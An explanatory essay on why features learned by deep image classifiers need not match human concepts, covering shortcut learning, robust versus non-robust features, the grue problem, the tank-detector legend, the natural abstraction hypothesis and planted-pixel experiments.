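# Intelligible and unintelligible features in deep networks: why what a network learns need not match human concepts

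## What a feature is, and which features people can name

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect examples, attach the right answer (the label) to each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the network's answers mostly agree with the labels. They do not write rules for the task themselves. A deep network calculates in many successive layers. A network whose job is to tell two or more classes of input apart, such as cats from dogs or spam from ordinary mail, is a discriminator. Some researchers use that word only for one half of a particular kind of image-generating system, but it fits any network with this job.

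The labels specify what the network should answer, but not how it should reach that answer. A network that recognises dogs sometimes uses the features people would look for themselves, as they often assume. It may also rely on other features that correlate with the label in the examples, and these need not have a name in any human language.

"Feature" is the usual word for something a network might rely on. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a real number. A photograph's average brightness is a feature in this sense, and so is how furry it looks, if some calculation turns the photograph into a furriness score. The definition also includes functions that nobody has ever thought of.

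Suppose a network has to sort photographs into two classes, A and B, and three features predict the class. The sky is cloudy in most A photographs and clear in most B photographs. A screen in view is usually on in A and off in B. The red value of one pixel, the ninth in the seventeenth row, tends to be high in A and low in B. Cloudiness and the state of the screen are intelligible features because a person can name them and recognise them in new cases. The pixel's red value is an unintelligible feature because a network can compute it but it corresponds to no human concept.

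All three may predict the label equally well. To measure this, Ilyas and colleagues write the two labels as +1 and −1, rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and average the product of feature and label over the data, which gives E[y · f(x)]. A result near 0 means that the feature does not go up or down with the label, and a result near 1 means that it almost determines the label. This average is one measure of a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data.

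Some researchers define the word more narrowly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reserve "feature" for a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, though they accept that networks may also have concepts with no natural human description. Under that definition, an unintelligible feature is a contradiction in terms. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider several definitions but do not confidently settle on one. They dislike "any function of the input" because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", and "any property people understand" because a protein-folding network might discover a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also prefer a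 definition that does not depend on human concepts.

The complaint about mixtures is fair. The broad definition doesn't specify which functions a trained network computes. Only experiments can settle that, but the definition at least leaves the question open to them. The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for a component inside a network and for the property of the input that the component responds to. Cloudiness is a feature in the second sense, and the neuron that responds to it, if there is one, is a feature in the first.

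### From pixel channels to clouds and screens

Even a tiny picture has millions of features, and hardly any of them have names. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a widely used collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high. Each image has 1,024 red values, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue, which makes 3,072 pixel channels, and each channel holds a one-byte value from 0 to 255. Every channel is a feature. The difference between any two channels is also a feature, which adds about 4.7 million more.

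A network makes further features out of these. A typical layer, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, is a linear function followed by a non-linearity: each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple bend, for instance one that turns every negative number into zero. To read off the red value of one pixel, a neuron needs a weight of 1 on that channel and 0 on the other 3,071. A rough cloud meter is not much harder. Take the top ten rows, which hold 320 pixels, put a weight of 1/320 on each of their blue values and −1/320 on each of their red values, and ignore everything else. Clear blue sky gives a large positive number and grey cloud gives something near zero. (A blue wall would fool it.)

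No single weighted sum can find a lit screen, because the screen may be anywhere in the picture and at any angle. A network can instead detect it over several layers. A neuron that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbour's responds to an edge. Later neurons can combine edges into corners, and still later ones can combine corners into a rectangle that is brighter than its surroundings. Real image networks show a broadly similar progression. Barez and colleagues report that Zeiler and Fergus, who visualised the inside of one in 2014, found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in the deeper ones. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features that reach it, adds a constant, and outputs A if the total is positive and B if it is negative.

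Training sets the network's weights by repeatedly computing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss depends only on the answers and labels, not on whether people can name the features.

### Four ways to be unintelligible

Some features are too faint for people to see. Suppose a fixed pattern assigns a plus or a minus to each of the 3,072 channels. In class A, each plus raises its channel by one level out of 255 and each minus lowers it by one. In class B, the shifts are reversed. Suppose also that each channel varies from photograph to photograph, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 20 levels. A person would see no difference between the classes, and judging by a single channel would give the right answer about 52 per cent of the time. A neuron that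 adds up all 3,072 channels with the correct signs would be right about 99.7 per cent of the time, because the small shifts accumulate while the variation largely cancels.

Cameras and software leave real traces of this sort. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the marks that JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the choice of camera leave in pixel values. These marks correlate with what a photograph shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The marks also show why the definition of "intelligible" needs both its parts. "JPEG quality" is a good name, but a person who knows it still cannot look at two ordinary photographs and sort them by it.

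Other features are easy to see but have no word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of exactly how the chairs around a table are placed in relation to the speaker. Everyone in the room can see this, but it comes up too rarely for people to have a word for it. They argue that words survive when they are general enough to be used often and specific enough to tell the listener something. The features a network learns don't have to meet these conditions, so if one arrangement of chairs separated two classes, the network could use it.

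The red value of a single pixel is easy to detect and compute, and a person can specify it exactly by row and column. But it has no meaning, because it does not correspond to any object, surface or event. If the photographer had stood a step to the left, the same pixel would have recorded something else. Being able to describe a feature is therefore not enough to make it a concept. Nelson Goodman's "grue", which Buckner (2020) takes up in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, is a famous philosophical example of a property that is easy to define but that nobody uses to sort emeralds. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it.

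Other features are too complex to state briefly. Hewitt and colleagues concede that patient researchers might be able to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, but the description could be long and cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time one wanted to mention a house. The unknown chemical structure that Elhage and colleagues imagine might be one of these features. A rule that combines forty measurements in proportions no one could keep in mind would be another, even if each measurement were easy to understand.

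These conditions can overlap, and some of them can be overcome. An instrument can make a faint pattern visible, and people can coin a word for something they keep noticing. It is less clear what would make the lone pixel intelligible.

### Intelligible is not the same as reliable

Cloudiness is a very easy feature to name, but it may still be a bad one to rely on. Suppose the A photographs were all taken during a wet week in November and the B photographs in July. A network that classifies the photographs by cloudiness will do well on these pictures and badly on next year's.

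The standard check does not catch this. Engineers set aside part of the data before training (10,000 of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10) and later measure the network's accuracy on it. This held-out test exposes a network that has only memorised its training examples. But the held-out photographs come from the same November and the same July as the training photographs, so a network that relies on the sky passes. It can fail after a distribution shift, which is a change between training and use in how inputs arise or in how features relate to labels. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails under other conditions is called a shortcut.

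In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person could easily understand any of these rules, but nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended one.

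Shortcuts can be unintelligible too. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings, and trained networks on the result. As they strengthened the link between class and settings, accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link and fell on the original test photographs. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition that covers all such cases. One reason is surely that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on conditions absent from the training data.

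A feature that nobody can name may still be a reliable signal. Buckner approaches this through Goodman's question of why people trust "green" and not "grue" when they predict the colour of the next emerald. The philosopher W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped human senses to notice properties that were useful for our ancestors to track. That gives some reason to trust the familiar properties, but no reason to think that unfamiliar ones will fail. Buckner suggests that progress on problems such as protein folding may depend on features that people find inscrutable. He also cautions that some of these features may be artefacts of the method, as a lens flare is an artefact of the camera. An artefact can be useful for prediction without being a fact about the thing in the picture.

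People can also make a network fail deliberately with an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input computed to alter the network's answer. In the best-known case, which Buckner reproduces, a change too slight for people to notice led a network to label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label on ordinary inputs but a perturbation within a set limit can make it predict the wrong one.

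A feature can be robust and still be incomprehensible to humans. Buckner treats "non-robust" and "incomprehensible to humans" as equivalent, and the two properties do often occur together, but the formal definition of non-robustness doesn't refer to humans. If each channel can change by at most eight levels, the faint pattern described above is non-robust, because a change of two levels in each channel turns A's pattern into B's. But the lone pixel's red value, which means nothing to anybody, is a robust feature if it is around 200 in class A and around 40 in class B, because a change of eight levels can't reverse that difference.

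### The tank detector

The most famous story about a network that relied on the wrong feature is probably not true. In the usual telling, the US Army wanted to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, then trained a network on half of them. It sorted the other half perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

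The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the tank story and finds that they differ on almost every detail. In a version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks stood in sunshine. In another, the network learned the time of day, because the photographer shot the tanks in the morning and the empty scene in the afternoon. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that two rolls of film differed in darkness after they were developed. In some versions the network fails on held-out photographs, which would suggest memorisation rather than a shortcut. None of the versions can be traced to a report of the experiment.

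There is some evidence for two events in the 1960s. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. According to Kanal, it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin also recalled standing up after a talk on tank detection and saying that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. There is no sign that anyone confirmed this. The essay suggests that Fredkin may have been talking about Kanal and Randall's work, and that his remark became a discovery as the story was retold. If so, the remark may well have been wrong, because their method included a step that removes overall brightness.

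The tank story is a legend, but networks do fail in this way. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. The legend is a poor guide to harder cases, though, because people can name every feature blamed in it (clouds, shadows, dark film) and find it by looking at the photographs. If the network had relied on the red value of one pixel, or on a pattern that changed pixel values across the whole image by only one level, someone could have looked through all 200 photographs and found nothing.

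## Why training to tell classes apart does not ask for human concepts

The loss only compares the network's answers with the labels, so a feature can lower it only to the extent that the feature's values help predict the label. If two features have the same statistical relation to the label, the lowest loss a network can reach is the same with either one, even if people have a name for only one of them.

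Suppose that half of the photographs belong to class A and half to class B. The sky is cloudy in 90 per cent of A and clear in 90 per cent of B, and the red value of the one pixel is high in 90 per cent of A and low in 90 per cent of B. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right class, averaged over all the photographs and measured in nats. A network that ignores the picture and always gives each class 50 per cent has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. A network that uses only the sky does best if it gives A a probability of 90 per cent under cloud and 10 per cent under a clear sky. Its loss is then −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.325 nats. A network that uses only the pixel's red value can reach the same loss, because the red value predicts the class equally well.

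A network can use both features. If their errors are independent within each class, using both can bring the loss down to about 0.179 nats. Accuracy stays at 90 per cent, because the features disagree on 18 per cent of the photographs, and there the network's prediction is no better than chance. A third feature, the lit screen, can break these ties. If it is also right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the other two, a majority vote of the three is right 97.2 per cent of the time. Without the pixel, accuracy drops back to 90 per cent. So as long as the pixel adds information, a network that leaves it out cannot reach as low a loss.

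Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, applies this argument to prediction in general. The best possible answers depend only on P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y given the input X. If every mistake counts the same, the best answer is the most probable label. Some of the best answers change if an engineer decides that mistaking a leopard for an elephant is worse than mistaking it for a cheetah, but the loss still depends only on the answers, not on how the network reaches them. P(Y | X) also does not specify what causes Y, so a network can use an effect of Y, or a coincidence, as readily as a cause. One of Freiesleben's examples is a lending model whose answer can change if the applicant buys a bird. Pet owners may well repay their loans more often, but buying a pet does not make anyone more creditworthy.

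Which feature a network learns depends both on the lowest loss that each feature allows and on how easily the network's layers can extract that feature.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues put the argument into formulas. They call a feature f ρ-useful, for a positive number ρ, if their measure of predictivity, the average of label times rescaled feature, is at least ρ:

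E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ.

(If the average is negative, −f is the useful feature.) Cloudiness, written as +1 for cloudy and −1 for clear, agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time and disagrees 10 per cent, so its average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The pixel's average is also 0.8.

Their classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, b + Σ w_f · f(x), and outputs the sign. The simplest loss they consider is minus the average of the label y times that sum. Multiplying it out gives one term for each feature, −w_f · E[y · f(x)], so a feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, E[y · f(x)]. In animal classification, the loss therefore doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over any other feature that predicts equally well. With cross-entropy, the overlap between features also matters, as the three-way vote showed, but whether people have a name for a feature still doesn't.

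The second definition brings in an adversary. A feature is γ-robustly useful, for a positive γ, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to the input x, and "inf" means that the average uses the most damaging of these changes for each input. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ well above zero but fails the second condition for every γ of zero or more.

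We can apply the formula to the earlier examples of the lone pixel and the faint pattern, with an adversary who can change each channel by up to eight levels. The pixel's red value is 200 in class A and 40 in class B, which rescale to +1 and −1. The adversary can shift the rescaled value by only 0.1, so the pixel is robustly useful with γ = 0.9. The faint pattern has a usefulness of about 0.94 on ordinary photographs, but its worst-case average falls to about −6.6 because the adversary can shift all 3,072 channels at once.

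Engineers can build the adversary into training by replacing the ordinary loss with E[max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y)], the average of the worst loss L that any permitted change δ can produce. A network trained this way gains nothing from the faint pattern, but it can still use the pixel. Robust training does add a human preference, since a person chooses Δ, but the preference is for features that survive small changes, whether or not people have names for them.

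Ilyas and colleagues concede that, under the definition, mixing a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. For example, a mixture of cloudiness and fragile noise would predict the label only because cloudiness does. They argue that their experiments on altered image collections rule out this explanation for their results.

### How faint signals add up

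The faint pattern's strength came from adding up thousands of channels that were each almost useless alone. For example, suppose 1,000 pixel channels each average 0.1 standard deviations higher in class A than in class B. The classes are equally common, and within each class the channels are independent and normally distributed. A network that uses only one channel does best with a threshold halfway between the two averages, 0.05 standard deviations from each, and is then right 52 per cent of the time.

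If the network adds up all 1,000 channels, the gap between the class averages grows in proportion to the number of channels, to 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of that number, to about 31.6, because channels that happen to be high often offset channels that happen to be low. The gap is now 3.16 standard deviations, so the halfway point lies 1.58 standard deviations from each average and the network is right about 94 per cent of the time. In general, with n channels and a shift of d in each, the accuracy is Φ(d√n / 2), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

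About 657 such channels are enough to match the 90 per cent accuracy of cloudiness. Their total also allows a lower loss, about 0.24 nats instead of 0.325, because it indicates which photographs are borderline, whereas "cloudy or clear" has the same value for every cloudy photograph. A person who inspected the channels one at a time would reasonably dismiss each one.

Real pixels are correlated. Neighbouring pixels usually record the same surface, and a change in the light makes the whole picture brighter or darker. Suppose that every pair of channels has a correlation of 0.1 within each class. If all 1,000 shifts go in the same direction, accuracy falls to about 56 per cent, and adding more channels barely helps, because the signal looks just like an ordinary change in brightness. If half of the shifts go up and half go down, the network can subtract one half from the other, which cancels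 the shared variation, and accuracy is about 95 per cent. So some faint patterns remain useful despite correlation, and in this example it is the pattern that looks least like a change to the whole scene.

Buckner reports that Gabriel Goh, in a response to Ilyas and colleagues, calls a collection of this kind an "ensemble". Its members are useless individually but combine into something useful if they are sufficiently uncorrelated. Buckner thinks science might want to keep some ensembles, which people might call textures if they could see them.

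### Green emeralds and ugly ducklings

Philosophers had found much the same problem in human reasoning. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue if the date in the definition of "grue" is still in the future. The evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two generalisations lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after that date. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing predicates that people may project onto new cases from those they may not.

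Goodman argued, as Buckner recounts it, that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since "green" can be defined with a date too. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the contrived property, because it has to be defined as grue before the date and bleen after it. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" because the word is entrenched in their practice, which may be an accident of history.

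The training photographs are like the emeralds examined so far, and the photographs in a held-out test are like more emeralds examined before the date. But green and grue agree on every emerald yet seen, whereas cloudiness and the pixel disagree on 18 per cent of the photographs. The data can therefore show that cloudiness and the pixel are two features, but not which of them will still predict the label next year.

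Quine traced the preference for "green" to evolution. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he counts our inborn sense of similarity among our "animal endowments", but adds that science moves away from it and towards a similarity that its own hypotheses determine. His appeal to evolution doesn't help predict what a network will learn. A network has no ancestors whose survival depended on noticing ripe fruit, so any human sense of similarity it has must come from something else.

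If resemblance depends on the number of shared properties, and every possible group of things counts as a property, a duckling resembles a swan as much as another swan does. Among two swans and a duckling, the two swans belong together in exactly two groups, the group of both swans and the group of all three animals. Either swan also belongs together with the duckling in exactly two groups. Goodman gave the general formula that any two of n things share 2^(n−2) properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, examines a more careful version, the "theorem of the ugly duckling", which counts the predicates that two things both satisfy. Watanabe, who devised that theorem, proved a general theorem in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) that covers both the ugly duckling and the grue emerald.

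Blumson rightly rejects the conclusion about ducklings. He keeps a broad view of what counts as a property, but he measures resemblance by weighting shared properties according to how natural or important they are, instead of simply counting them. The pattern-recognition website 37steps makes a similar point for engineers. If every combination of the original features counts, all objects are equally different, so someone must have a prior preference about how to represent them.

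This matters for networks because the definition counts any function of the input as a feature. If all functions counted equally, two photographs of dogs would be no more alike than a dog and a lorry. A learner that was equally likely to learn any function could not generalise, because for every function that fits the training photographs and gives "dog" for a new picture, another fits them just as well and gives "lorry". Networks do generalise, so they must be more likely to learn some functions than others. The labels on the training photographs can't be the only source of this bias, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it resembles the bias people have.

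### Real properties and artefacts

A predictive feature that nobody can see may belong to the thing in the picture, or it may be an artefact, which Buckner treats as a third category beside signal and noise. His best example is his own migraines. When he cycled through a certain forest in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably brought on an aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. He had visual migraines nowhere else during his time in Germany. The aura predicted perfectly that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

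Some birds have an extra kind of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to people may have striking contrasts for them. A scientist who dismissed these contrasts would misunderstand the mating display. A feature is therefore not necessarily an artefact just because people can't see it. Buckner suggests that protein folding may be a similar case. The first version of AlphaFold beat the leading analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Drawing on related work, he speculates that such success may depend on "interaction fingerprints" that are distributed along the whole chain and are too complex for people to grasp.

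Buckner proposes several ways to tell the difference. Researchers could classify the strange features and trace each kind to the design choices that produce it, as engineers did with the checkerboard marks that some image generators left in pictures. They could train networks of very different designs on the same data and see whether the feature keeps appearing. Or they could intervene to see whether the feature can be removed without changing anything in the world, as medicine can stop an aura without changing the forest. Buckner acknowledges a weakness in the second method, which is that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices cause which features.

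The compression marks described earlier are hard to classify in this scheme. Networks of very different designs could all find them, because they are in the file. But they come from a camera or a piece of software, and a photograph of the same football match made with different settings would not have them. Whether they count as artefacts depends on what the investigator wants to know, which is Buckner's view of artefacts generally.

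### Do hard tasks force human concepts?

Freiesleben finds that many machine learning researchers also infer that networks have human concepts from what the networks can do. Networks now do things that only people could do before, such as describing pictures and writing text, and people rely on concepts to do these things. These researchers conclude that the networks must have developed the same concepts, and they usually add that individual units of the network store them.

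He tests the inference with a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use features that define the classes, such as the object's shape, or other cues that people use, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater. It could also use fine texture that is typical of sweaters, which people don't go by. If the shoes in the collection happen to stand against a certain background, the background would work too, at least on that collection. All four kinds of feature would produce correct answers, so correct answers don't reveal which kind the network has learned.

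Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, add two reasons why people might share concepts when networks do not. People have to talk to one another about the world, which is hard if each person divides it up differently, and they have to handle many different tasks. A network that learns a single classification has to do neither, and shortcuts are often enough for it.

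A harder task excludes many features because they are too weak to separate the classes. One pixel may separate two classes, but it can't separate a thousand kinds of object under changing light. Texture spread over a whole image, or a sum of faint signals, may still be enough, even if it matches no human concept. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data, which would not work if the network had learned only the quirks of one dataset. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and he speculates that there are probably more useful non-human concepts than human ones.

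### Where human concepts can get in

The indifference argument covers only the loss, but what a network learns also depends on the architecture, starting weights and training procedure that engineers choose. Each choice makes some functions easier to learn than others. In the early layers of a convolutional network, for example, each unit takes input from only a small patch of neighbouring units, which suits local patterns such as edges better than sums of scattered pixels. These biases might make human concepts easier or harder to learn, and only experiments can show which.

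The labels bring in human concepts more directly. If people decide which photographs show dogs, the network approximates a human concept, or at least a record of how people apply one. A good network's output will then be intelligible even if the features leading up to it are not. This is easy to overlook in the A and B example, where the classes have no meaning of their own. But human labels don't guarantee that the network classifies pictures the way people do, because it can match their judgments on ordinary pictures by means that no person would use.

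The rest of the data may also reflect human concepts. Sotala discussed an example from language in 2015. Researchers had trained systems on simple tasks with words, such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and each word ended up as a point in a space of many dimensions. The step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", although the systems had not been trained to produce this pattern. Sotala used the example to support the idea that there is one best way to organise a given kind of data for a given task, which people and machines might both arrive at. He accepted as fair the objection that people had written the sentences, so the system was recovering human ways of dividing up the world.

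That objection counts against a universal law of concepts. It is also a reason to expect current networks to learn more intelligible features, since so much of their training data consists of things people wrote, drew or chose to photograph. A network that has to predict English captions needs distinctions that English makes. In a comment below his post, Sotala added that where the data do not already supply human concepts, a network would match them only under two conditions. The same organisation would have to be best for both brain cells and digital computers, and the brain would have to have evolved something close to it. He thought the first condition was probably untrue if taken literally.

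Training on varied tasks should help too. A network with limited capacity and many tasks gains by building features that several tasks can share, such as detectors for edges or wheels, which can serve hundreds of labels. A red pixel that separates A from B is useless for nearly everything else. Freiesleben expects more from systems that generate images or text, because generating something requires a richer set of concepts than classifying it. But different tasks can also lead to different concepts. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island and track its position against the stars as they sail between two others. Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist. Both groups were human and understood navigation, but their tools and methods had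 given them concepts that they could hardly translate.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The strongest case for shared concepts rests on the structure of the world rather than on the training loss. John Wentworth set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but only its angle of rotation affects the rest of the gearbox. In a box of bouncing balls, chaos soon wipes out all information about exact positions and speeds, leaving only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. The hypothesis has three parts: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away; these summaries are the concepts people use; and a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

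If this is right, a learner with several things to predict would benefit from representing cloudiness, but hardly at all from representing the lone pixel. A person can detect an overcast sky from almost any patch of it, from the missing shadows, or from the dull light on a wall, but can infer very little else from the exact red value of one pixel.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise version for two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables of their own, called latents. The theorem rests on two conditions:

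- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

Bob's latent must satisfy mediation. If Alice's satisfies both mediation and redundancy, it is a function of any latent Bob could use, because everything the two parts have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and redundancy makes Alice's latent something they have in common. The converse also holds. Since Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, Alice can be certain of a translation only if hers can be worked out from each part alone. Temperature is the standard example. It can be worked out from any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium, and once it is known, distant chunks give no further information about each other. The theorem also allows for small errors, which matters because real cases are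 seldom exact.

This answers the worry that two minds could predict equally well and share nothing. But Wentworth and Lorell note that such latents do not always exist. The theorem also fits discriminators poorly, because Bob has to account for how the parts of his world relate to each other, while a discriminator has to predict only the label. It can do that without modeling how one corner of a photograph relates to another. A system that predicts whole images or texts is closer to Bob's position.

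Information can also be redundant in an image and still be invisible to people. JPEG compression leaves marks all over a photograph, so a program can estimate the compression settings from many different patches, just as a person can tell the colour of a bike from many small patches of it. By the standard of redundancy, the settings are a good candidate for a natural abstraction, but nobody can sort ordinary photographs by them at a glance.

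*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of this research, found further gaps. No theorem showed that actual learners converge on these abstractions, or that the abstractions are discrete rather than shading into one another through endless slight variants. The definitions also depend on how an observer divides the world into variables. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. But describing the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles can remove this redundant information. Two systems may also hold the same information in forms that are practically impossible to translate between, as a text and its encrypted version do.

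To overturn the indifference argument, the hypothesis's supporters would have to show that networks trained only on labels learn these summaries and rely on little else. The second part is harder to show, because a network can represent clouds well and still use the pixel, since the pixel lowers the loss. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* separates a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a "unique" one, making the related point that short summaries may serve prediction very well without being the only ones that do.

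The 2021 post proposed to settle such questions by computing the information that matters at a distance in a simulated world, training various learners on that world, and checking whether they had found the same summaries as people. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer" that could find the abstractions in any environment. Almost two years later, Chan and colleagues wrote that the project had produced no major empirical test. They thought research on the internals of real networks was already making progress on whether different systems learn the same abstractions, and advised readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for most of the hypothesis.

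## Planted features and what a network picks when it has a choice

Researchers can find out which feature a network uses by planting one in the training images. They choose a feature, such as the colour of a pixel, and make it predict the label as well as the pictured objects do. After training, they remove the planted feature or add it to images of the wrong class. The network will still answer correctly if it relies on the objects, but not if it relies on the planted feature. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the difference, because its images also contain the planted feature.

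### One pixel per class

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, planted a single pixel in each training image. They wanted people to be able to publish photographs that nobody could use to train a network without permission. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of image. For each class they chose one position and one colour, set the pixel in that position to that colour in every training image of the class, and changed nothing else.

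They chose the pixels by search. An image has 1,024 positions, and they considered only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each fully off or fully on. That makes 8,192 candidates for each class. For each candidate, they measured the distance between its colour and the colour already at that position in each image of the class, then divided the average distance by the variance of the distances. The score is high when the new pixel differs from the old ones by a large and consistent amount. If the images of one class were nearly always dark in one corner, for example, a white pixel there would score well. The search needs no network and takes about 30 seconds.

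ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers, correctly classifies 94.01 per cent of the ordinary test images after training on the ordinary training images, but only 15.56 per cent after training on the altered ones. Guessing would get 10 per cent. Five other networks also failed, including two vision transformers, whose design is quite different from that of convolutional networks. Versions of one network with between 370,000 and 146 million weights all scored between about 15 and 22 per cent, with no clear trend by size. On 100 classes of the larger ImageNet collection, training on altered images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.18 to 9.68 per cent.

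These failures show that the networks hadn't learned the objects, so Wu and colleagues tested whether they had learned the pixels instead. They took the change they had made to each training image, added it to a different image, and gave that image the label that went with the change. A ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images predicted these labels 9.82 per cent of the time, which is chance. The one trained on altered images predicted them 72.43 per cent of the time, although most of the pictures now showed something else. This figure might have been higher if the planted colours had been copied exactly. Wu and colleagues added the difference between the old colour and the new one, which reproduces the planted colour exactly only if both pictures started with the same colour at that position.

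A network could still have learned to classify the altered images by their objects, since the ResNet-18 trained on ordinary images classified 99.52 per cent of them correctly. But the network trained on the altered images learned the pixel rule instead, and learned it sooner. When it reached 90 per cent accuracy on its training images, its weights had moved much less from their starting values than they did with ordinary images. Even a network that had already learned ordinary CIFAR-10 switched to the pixel rule when its training continued on the altered images.

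Wu and colleagues also compared the pixel with an older way of spoiling images, which spreads computed changes of at most eight levels per channel over the whole picture. They trained ResNet-18 on both kinds of altered image with several methods and tested it on ordinary images:

| Training method | Faint changes everywhere | One pixel per class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.58% | 15.56% |
| Adversarial, up to eight levels per channel | 83.02% | 11.08% |
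| Blanking out random patches | 25.83% | 61.68% |
| Blanking out patches and random distortions | 36.26% | 79.70% |

In the second row, adversarial training defeats the faint changes but not the planted pixel, which agrees with the earlier calculation. Blanking out patches works against the pixel because it sometimes hides the pixel, making it less predictive.

### A pixel among 50,176

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, made the pixel harder to find. The psychologists wanted to know whether convolutional networks, like people, tend to go by an object's shape when something else predicts its class equally well. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) and replaced one pixel in each. Its position and colour varied from image to image around an average for the class, so the network could not rely on one exact spot. Their two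 networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet.

They tested each network on new images with the right pixel for the class, with the pixel of another class, and with no pixel. Accuracy was almost perfect with the right pixel. With no pixel it was near chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16. With the wrong pixel it was at or below chance. Accuracy below chance is strong evidence that a network is following the misleading pixel, because guessing would be right one time in ten. The networks also learned to rely on patterns of scattered black and white dots, which covered between 3 and 6 per cent of the picture, depending on the class, and which people find hard to tell apart.

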